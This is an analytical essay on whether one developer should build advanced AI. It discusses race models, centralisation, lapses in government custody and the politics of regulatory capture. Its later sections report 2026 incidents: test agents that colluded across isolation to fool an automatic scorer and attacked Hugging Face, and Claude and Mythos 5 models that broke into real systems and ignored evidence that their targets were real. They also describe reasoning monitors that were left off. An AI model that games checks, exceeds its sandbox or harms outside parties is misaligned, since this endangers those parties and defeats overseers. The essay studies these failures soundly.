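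The race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. With two teams and the same values of µ and e, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and remains 67 per cent if they also know each other's. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut back on safety, while a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. This is a problem for inspection schemes that would show rivals how close they are. However, according to the paper, secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

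Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the paper's formulas give a 3.0 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. But when µ is 1, so that skimping on safety helps a team a lot, the chance rises from 56 per cent with two teams to 72 per cent with five. More teams therefore reduce the danger where skill matters much more than risk-taking and the danger is already low, so this result should give little reassurance to anyone who believes premise 1.

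A bigger difficulty for premise 2 is that, in the model, a team with no rivals chooses complete safety and so never causes a disaster. This assumes that a careful developer knows how to make powerful AI safe, which Scher and colleagues deny. The model also leaves out any harm the winner might do with an AI that works as intended. It gives a good reason to expect a single developer to be less hasty, but it can't show that the developer's total risk is low.

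### Later models of the race

Whether fewer developers means less danger depends heavily on who is harmed when a developer neglects safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues give every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, so a disaster hurts all of them equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race in which a developer that ignores safety moves faster and avoids the cost of precautions, but bears the risk itself. Assigning the risk to that developer seems more realistic for a faulty product than for a catastrophe.

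*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone does not necessarily make developers cautious. If a rival will cause the same catastrophe when a developer holds back, the developer faces that loss either way, so only the advantage of going first affects its decision.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which two firms can continuously adjust their speed while safety research catches up. When the danger is low, they race. When it is intermediate, two outcomes are stable: both firms race, or both hold back to let safety catch up. Faster progress on safety makes restraint more likely but doesn't rule out a race. At intermediate danger, two firms might therefore avoid racing without merging, if each expects the other to hold back.

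The advantage of winning also matters, because racing makes sense only if coming second is bad enough. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a player that wins safely gets 1 and a player that loses safely gets 1 − W, so W is the advantage of winning. A player that races has a safety level of 0.85. If that is its chance of avoiding disaster and W is 0.1, racing is worth at most 0.85, while pausing alongside its rival is worth at least 0.9, even if the player is certain to lose.

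Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the most direct support for premise 2. Gan models laboratories that decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slowly leaves more time for safety research, but a laboratory that goes slowly may lose a commercial prize. It accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces cumulative danger by at least this much:

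N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly loss from waiting, κ is how much a month's lead improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the laboratories stand to gain. With Gan's figures for three laboratories, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 per cent plus 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. The hurdle is higher when there are more laboratories, so they race harder. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

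These percentages illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three laboratories would race at the speed assumed in the scenario. The model also divides a fixed amount of danger among the laboratories. If each extra laboratory adds its own danger instead, individual laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five.

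With only one laboratory, the second part of the formula disappears and the hurdle falls to r. But the hurdle is also r for three laboratories if a rule sets the same pace for all of them. In Gan's calculation, such a rule cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. An enforceable speed limit would therefore give the benefit of having one developer without forbidding others to develop AI. The limit has to be enforceable because each laboratory would gain by breaking a voluntary pledge.

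Gan also finds that open publication could stop the race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately and in full, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. A ban on publishing would prevent this slowdown. In practice, however, laboratories publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

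The number of developers is a poor guide on its own, as two more results show. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Yet the policies that help in some versions of their model include both merging firms and "cautious public entry", in which the government adds a careful developer of its own. Choi and colleagues find that firms sometimes wait too long to release anything because they want to learn from a rival's experience first.

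### One Western project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson apply these questions to actual institutions in Forethought's paper on a single Western AGI project. They define centralising as either merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down every project except the leader. By "Western" they mostly mean American. In the discussion of the paper, they clarified that centralisation depends on whether only one project does pre-training, the expensive first stage of training, so several companies whose training runs need a regulator's approval don't count as centralised.

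They accept that one project would reduce racing between Western developers, but think the reduction may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside a large project can still compete with each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Customers may also choose the safer product if they can tell which one it is.

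The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling chips could give the United States a bigger lead and so more time to slow down later, but bureaucracy or a faster Chinese effort could eliminate that lead.

Theft matters because a thief can gain dangerous abilities without having to develop them. A single project has fewer systems to guard, more money to guard them with and probably better help from the government. But it is also a more valuable target, and China might start trying to steal from it earlier. Hadshar and Davidson add that a very large project can have more weak points than several small ones. A national project might have 1,000 employees a spy could recruit, compared with 300 across three laboratories of 100 each.

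A commenter on Forethought's paper argued the opposite, using admittedly invented numbers. Suppose a thief has a 50 per cent chance of getting into a single project. If there were three projects, each might attract less effort, so suppose the chance for each falls to 33 per cent. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 70 per cent. To match the single project, each of the three would have to reduce the thief's chance to about 21 per cent.

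Another commenter argued that several projects would be only as secure as the weakest of them. One of the paper's authors replied that the projects need security that is good enough, not security that matches a single project's, and expected the US government to be able to protect two to five projects to a high standard. If that is right, the risk of theft is a weak argument for allowing only one project, though it is still a reason to avoid having twenty.

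Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded against centralising, mainly because they feared that concentrated power could lead to a coup or permanent dictatorship. They were much more confident that the question is hard, and said nobody should be very sure that centralising would be good. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10 per cent, and had not modelled how to weigh that risk against the danger of concentrated power. A reader who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer a single, centralised project.

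### More attempts and slower progress

The most developed objection to their verdict in the comments compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned, nobody can tell which before drawing, and more projects mean more draws. The commenter argued that one bad draw does more harm than a good draw can repair, because destroying or controlling people is easier than protecting them. This argument differs from the unilateralist's curse, which concerns people who disagree about whether to act, because drawing from the urn would be dangerous even if everyone agreed about the odds.

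One author replied that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment. Five projects, two of which succeed, may be better than one project with a two-in-five chance of success, because a successful project can share its method or use its AI to check other people's AIs. The author also feared a misaligned AI with no rivals more than one surrounded by powerful aligned AIs.

Whether fewer developers means less danger depends mainly on whether one success can make up for several failures, and the evidence on that is mixed. The commenter doubted that companies would hand valuable methods to competitors, and saw little sign that they were competing to improve safety. The commenter later noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers had used them anyway because they were more capable. The author agreed that this weakened the case for relying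 on customers, but doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better. The author had also become more worried about racing, and now thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

That is a guess, but a sensible one. Going from six projects to two removes most of the extra chances for something to go wrong and much of the racing, while leaving a second group of experts who can notice the first group's mistakes. Going from two to one removes the last rival, which was also the only remaining independent check.

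Another commenter thought the paper had missed the most important consideration: centralising would "massively slow down capabilities progress". People drew opposite lessons from two historical cases, neither of which shows what would happen with AI. The Manhattan Project sped up work on the atomic bomb, but the commenter pointed out that it didn't really merge rival projects, because almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before. The commenter also said that many fusion energy groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, until funding concentrated on one expensive type of reactor, the tokamak, and progress slowed drastically. Someone else replied that fusion needed better magnets and materials, and that this difficulty probably caused the centralisation.

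The paper lists bureaucracy as a reason that a single project might fail to increase America's lead, but concedes that the same delay favours centralising for someone who wants more time to solve alignment. In Gan's model, slower development reduces the danger because safety knowledge keeps accumulating. Without that learning, going slowly just means spending longer with dangerous systems, and neither the racing laboratories nor whoever set a common rule for them would choose it. A restriction that kept outside researchers from studying frontier models could therefore waste some of the time it gained.

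Hadshar and Davidson suggest two ways to limit the number of dangerous training runs without giving one organisation complete control. A single project could do only pre-training and safety testing, then share models close to the frontier with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several developers could continue, but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. The second arrangement is licensing rather than exclusive development, and it would leave other developers in place to check the results.

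## What makes a developer responsible

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a developer with no rivals takes every precaution, and its precautions always work. Premise 3 is that some real developer would come close enough to this to justify a law forbidding everyone else's work. "Responsible" is a vague word for what that would take, because a developer can be careful and still have no right to decide for other people, or mean well and still have its models stolen.

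### Five requirements

The argument for exclusive development needs a developer with at least these qualities:

- Good aims: it wants to benefit people generally, including people outside its own company or country.
- Technical competence: it can build a powerful model that behaves as intended, and can tell when a model doesn't.
- Secure custody: it can stop thieves and dishonest employees from taking its models and methods, and can stop a model under test from acting on the outside world.
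- Accountability: outsiders can find out what it did, and can make it stop or pay for the harm.
- Legitimate authority: it has a right to take risks on behalf of the people who would suffer if it failed.

A developer can have some of these qualities and lack others. The NSA is a lawful agency of an elected government and employs some of the most skilled hackers in the world, but it has lost control of its own hacking tools. Congress and the courts oversee it mostly in secret, so outsiders find it hard to judge how accountable it is. A university laboratory may publish its work and be open to outside criticism, but it has no mandate from voters, and a competent thief could probably break in.

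Someone also has to judge whether a developer meets each requirement. Inspectors can test custody by trying to break in. Outside experts can test competence, but if Scher and colleagues are right that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, no expert can certify that a developer knows how. Courts and legislatures can hold a developer to account if they have the power to demand its records. Elections give a government authority over its own citizens, but people in other countries would share the danger without a vote. Good aims are the hardest to certify, because a company's charter and its executives' promises are weak evidence of how they would behave with far more power.

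Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance means that the government trusts the company with classified information. It is easily mistaken for a broader endorsement, but it doesn't cover whether the company's models will stay within the bounds of a test, which some of them failed to do in 2026.

### Dangerous research in government hands

Governments have held dangerous knowledge for a long time, so there is some record of how well they look after it.

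EternalBlue was a hacking tool that the NSA built around a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. Nobody has publicly established how the group obtained it. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other trusts in England's National Health Service. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

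The NSA failed to keep its tool from being stolen, and its technical competence made the failure worse because the tool worked so well. Accountability was also weak. Officials from several agencies, with the NSA as their secretariat, decided whether to tell companies about flaws like the one the tool exploited, and the White House did not publish their charter until November 2017. Restricting other people's research would not have prevented any of this, because the state itself did the dangerous research.

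The anthrax letters are a harder case, because some of the facts remain in doubt. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence against him. Investigators had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

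The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence in 2011. It found the genetic results consistent with the spores coming from a flask in Ivins's care, but said the science alone could not establish their origin. The FBI replied that it had also relied on ordinary detective work.

If the FBI was right, Ivins had permission to handle the spores he took, just as the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project had valid passes. The laboratory's aim of protecting people from anthrax would not have prevented the theft. Ivins had also helped the FBI analyse spores from the letters, because few people had the skills and many of them worked at the places under suspicion. If the FBI was wrong, the sender was probably someone with access to another laboratory's supply of the same strain, and nobody has identified them a quarter of a century later.

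The Soviet Union, by contrast, broke a treaty it helped administer. Along with the United States and Britain, it was a depositary of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, responsible for keeping the official text and receiving other countries' ratifications. While the treaty was coming into force, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and used it to develop the weapons the treaty banned. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, says it employed more than 30,000 people. Western governments learned how big it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

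Biopreparat had plenty of technical competence and kept its secret for about 15 years, but it lacked good aims and accountability. The treaty provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Alibek says he believed at the time that the Americans had a secret programme too, so some of the people making these weapons may have thought they were defending their country. A developer's sincere belief that its aims are good is therefore poor evidence that they are.

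Smallpox gives some support to limiting who can hold something dangerous. In 1978 the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked upstairs. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their stocks or gave them up, until only one American and one Soviet laboratory officially held any. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since, which is decent evidence that fewer custodians can mean fewer escapes. But Alibek says that the Soviet Union also turned smallpox into a weapon. World Health Organization inspectors can check a laboratory's locks and air filters, but they can't learn from them what the government in charge intends. Smallpox is also easier to guard than AI, because it can sit in a freezer for decades, while a developer has to run its models to learn anything from them.

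### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves using software tools. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

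The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, as the company admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms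 publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the day after.

Custody failed in a way that has no close parallel in the older cases, because the AI agents broke out themselves. Technical competence failed as well. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. It also had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. So OpenAI knew how to build a useful safeguard but did not use it where the danger was greatest, a management failure that more research would not have fixed.

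### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that in six of these runs Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. The tests should have had no internet connection, but they did, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built them had noticed. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

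Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew much of that explanation. It found that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that Mythos 5 in particular had disregarded strong signs that its targets were real. In a simulated test modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed anything this serious.

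The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that nothing suggested the company's systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". That seems fair, since Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. Afterwards it assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. This was a serious response, but it also suggests that few people had been doing this work before.

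### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests developers' models but doesn't build frontier models itself. It is among the few public bodies known to have run frontier models with their safeguards off, so its experience is some of the best evidence about how a government would manage such models.

In late July AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent.

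AISI was better than the companies at noticing the problem. The behaviour began on 25 July, general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff shut everything down within about an hour. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had judged that risk acceptable for older models and admits that it didn't revisit the judgment quickly enough as models improved. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, and it had resumed most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

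AISI has a better claim to legitimate authority than either company, since it answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament. That accountability did not improve Mythos 5's behavior. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports a follow-up experiment in which researchers repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and it attacked about as often as before. A government that relies on a company's model takes on that model's faults. If it trained its own, it would probably use similar methods and might well get similar faults.

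### Whether anyone else would have done better

None of this shows that other developers would have been safer. Very few organisations had models that could carry out such attacks, and a laboratory with weaker models would have had no such incidents however careless it was.

Counting disclosed incidents also tends to penalise careful and honest organisations. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them, and could probably have kept quiet about them. Incident rates are no better for ranking organisations. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500 and ten in 122 is about one in 12, but the higher rate comes from AISI, which deliberately connected its agents to the internet and chose a task meant to stretch them. The same caution applies to governments. The public knows about EternalBlue because it leaked, but doesn't know how many other tools the NSA has kept safe.

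The Indian Express reports that Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents. Because so many developers have reported it, the problem looks more like a weakness in how AI is currently trained across the industry than the fault of one company.

This is a good defence of OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI against the charge of being unusually careless, but it gives little support to premise 3. If the record can't show that other developers would have done better, it can't show that they would have done worse either, and someone who wants to forbid their work needs evidence that the chosen developer is better. That developer must also be good enough in absolute terms, because even the most careful company in the world might be unable to contain the models it builds.

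The 2026 record is most encouraging on accountability. OpenAI disclosed what had happened a day after it understood it, and Anthropic and AISI each did so within about a week. By contrast, when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president did not admit the truth until 1992.

However, the companies needed outsiders to get that far. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew it had caused one. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering records for METR. If Anthropic had been the only permitted developer, it would have had no rival's disclosure to learn from. A legal duty to search for incidents and report them might replace some of that outside pressure, but so far the United States has mostly relied on voluntary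 measures. In October three American agencies, including the NSA, published practices for handling AI agents that exceed their limits, and Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that nobody has to follow them.

### Who checks the developer

Outside reviewers can supply some of the missing evidence, but in 2026 they worked largely on terms that the companies agreed to. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought. There was far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR acknowledged that its worry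 about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but its dependence on invitations leaves it in a weaker position than a safety inspector who can arrive unannounced.

Anthropic had even more control over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

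The following month, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative in METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could at least tell readers about the redactions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

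His reason is respectable, and it would be stronger under exclusive development, which depends on keeping such methods from everyone else. The better a sole developer guards them, the harder it is for the public to see whether it meets the other requirements.

Deeper access would help. METR wants independent investigators to trace incidents like these to their causes, which it thinks could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks and question staff, who may share confidential information. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host evaluators permanently. A government could go further and give inspectors a legal right to read everything. Those inspectors would know much more than METR does now, but they couldn't publish most of it, so the public would have to trust them instead of the developer.

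## The charge of self-interest against those who say only they should build it

Independent checks matter even more when the people warning about a technology also sell it. At a press briefing in Paris in June 2025, someone asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he then attributed three beliefs to Amodei: that AI is "so scary that only they should do it", that it costs too much for anyone else to attempt, and that Anthropic should be the only company building it because AI is powerful enough to take everyone's job.

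An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic can build safe and powerful AI. On a podcast at the end of July, Amodei called the allegation that he had said this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025), published on 1 August.

### What Amodei had argued

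Amodei's public record supports the denial, since he has proposed AI rules that don't reserve development for one company. In 2023 he asked the Senate for a "testing and auditing regime" for AI, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. By 2025 he was asking for a national transparency standard that would also cover Anthropic.

Huang exaggerated views that Anthropic and Amodei had expressed. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described Anthropic's belief in 2023 that leading on safety required building advanced models itself. Amodei said on the podcast that he had left OpenAI partly because he doubted the sincerity of leaders at rival companies, and that safety work fails under untrustworthy leaders. He also supports export controls meant to keep China behind. So he thinks some developers are more responsible than others and wants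 to hold some of them back, but he chooses which ones by country. Huang turned the claim to be more careful than rivals into a claim that only Anthropic should build AI.

By 2026 Huang was saying less about who should build AI and more about why people were afraid of it. In July he told Axios that talk of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage". In September, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. He testified to Congress late in the year. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who is openly hostile to him, thought his views hadn't changed.

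These remarks mix three charges: that the rules would protect the speaker's own market (self-interest), that he is building the thing he calls too dangerous to build (inconsistency), and that the danger isn't real (falsity).

### Who gains from the rules

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the charge of self-interest its best-known form in 1983. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited from the same laws, which shut their legal competitors for a day. Yandle argued that regulation does well politically when it has both kinds of supporter, because the Baptists supply a respectable reason and the bootleggers have money at stake. Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, calling the executives who wanted regulation bootleggers. But an executive can sincerely fear AI and also be likely to profit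 from the rules he wants.

A related idea is "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The usual example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years, as Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) notes. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026), a very partisan account, also quotes him in August 2026 comparing federal testing of models to a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

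The economic argument is sound but limited. An audit costs roughly the same whoever undergoes it, so it hurts a startup more than a company worth over a trillion dollars. Sacks's most specific complaint concerns model legislation that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated in Congress. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, he says it would apply to AI models trained with a hundredth of the compute that current frontier models need. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts the proposed threshold at 10^25 FLOP and current frontier models at about 10^27, and notes that the California and New York laws both use 10^26. A model would reach the proposed threshold with only about three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3. Sacks also believes that the draft would count the original training compute when a startup fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model, so a small firm could face the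 full set of duties.

A low threshold could be an honest attempt to anticipate more efficient training. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then in a little over four years a training run of 10^25 FLOP will match one of 10^27 FLOP today. But Congress could lower the threshold when that happens, so this is a weak reason to burden small developers now. The draft is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that the rules he supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies".

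It doesn't follow that Anthropic wrote the draft to hurt competitors. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had turned its published proposals into legislative language because congressional offices asked to see them in that form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, attacked the leaked bill on different grounds, as a compromise he would find unacceptable even on good terms.

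The critics also have something to gain. Nvidia sells more chips when governments restrict AI less, and the export controls that Anthropic supports would cost it sales in China. When Nvidia accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", it was defending its customers. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists invest in the kind of startup he says the rules would crush. Almost everyone in this dispute has something to gain, so that alone is not a good reason to dismiss an argument.

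### Why a bad motive doesn't make a warning false

In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. CFCs were still damaging the ozone layer. Inconsistency doesn't make a warning false either, so a doctor who smokes is still right to say that cigarettes are harmful.

Motives matter because most people can't check the danger themselves and have to rely on someone's word. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is real. A disinterested expert would warn about it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 30 per cent of the time if it weren't, so her warning should raise the listener's estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. If the expert instead profits from alarm and would warn 80 per cent of the time even if there were no danger, her warning should raise the estimate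 only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

The expert's interest makes her warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below the 50 per cent he started with. He would need evidence about the danger itself to conclude that it isn't real. Huang's reassurance is also weak evidence, because he would probably give it whether or not the danger was real.

Critics have offered some direct evidence. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, and that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization". But according to the article, OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. A forecaster who has been too alarmed before deserves somewhat less trust, but Amodei didn't predict that GPT-2 would destroy civilization, so its failure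 to do so doesn't count against him.

The better evidence comes from people with less to sell. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no model to market, reported in 2026 that agents it was testing had attacked real targets. This shows that Anthropic didn't invent the problem of controlling these models as marketing. It doesn't show that AI could end humanity, so it doesn't settle the matter against Huang. Sacks himself has called loss of control a legitimate worry, while arguing that people exaggerate it.

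Sacks presses the charge of inconsistency harder. In a September 2026 interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, he said of Amodei, "It doesn't make sense to me that you're running a Frontier AI company" while thinking frontier AI will end humanity. He wanted Amodei to explain how Anthropic can make AI safe or let someone else lead it. The demand is fair because what people do is evidence of what they believe. If Anthropic keeps building, either it doesn't believe its own warnings or it has a reason to build despite them.

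### George the chemist

Developers usually justify building powerful AI themselves by arguing that a worse developer would otherwise take the lead. Anthropic has called its strategy a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that declining to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

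The philosopher Bernard Williams tested this kind of reasoning in 1973 with the case of George, a chemist who can't find work and has a young family to support. An older colleague offers him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague points out that the research will go ahead without him, and that the other candidate has no scruples and would pursue it with more zeal.

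A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this was wrong. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is, and he is responsible for what he does in a way that he isn't responsible for what the other chemist does. Telling him to drop that commitment whenever doing so would have better results treats him as only a means of producing them, and overlooks what Williams called his integrity.

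The integrity objection is weaker against Amodei than against George, because Amodei doesn't think building AI is wrong in itself. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases. The objection applies much better to an engineer who believes nobody should build these models but does it anyway because a colleague would do it worse.

On consequences, however, George has a much better case than Anthropic. By taking the job, George would keep the zealot out of it, whereas OpenAI carried on after Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic. Suppose an existing developer has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a more careful newcomer has a 2 per cent chance. If the newcomer replaces the existing developer, the risk falls to 2 per cent. If both operate and their failures are independent, the risk rises to 1 − (0.96 × 0.98), or about 5.9 per cent. In this example, adding the newcomer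 reduces the total risk only if its presence cuts the existing developer's risk roughly in half.

George also knows what the other candidate is like, because Williams stipulates it. A founder has to guess how bad his competitors would be, and he stands to become very rich if he guesses that they would be worse than him. And even if George is right to take the job, that gives nobody a reason to forbid other people from studying chemistry. The defence can likewise justify a founder in building AI, but stopping everyone else from building it needs a separate reason.

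### When every developer reasons this way

OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would control AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over doubts about its direction and safety culture. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023 and also presented it as a safer alternative. Each group's reasoning, like Musk's, led to another laboratory, although at most one of the three can be the safest.

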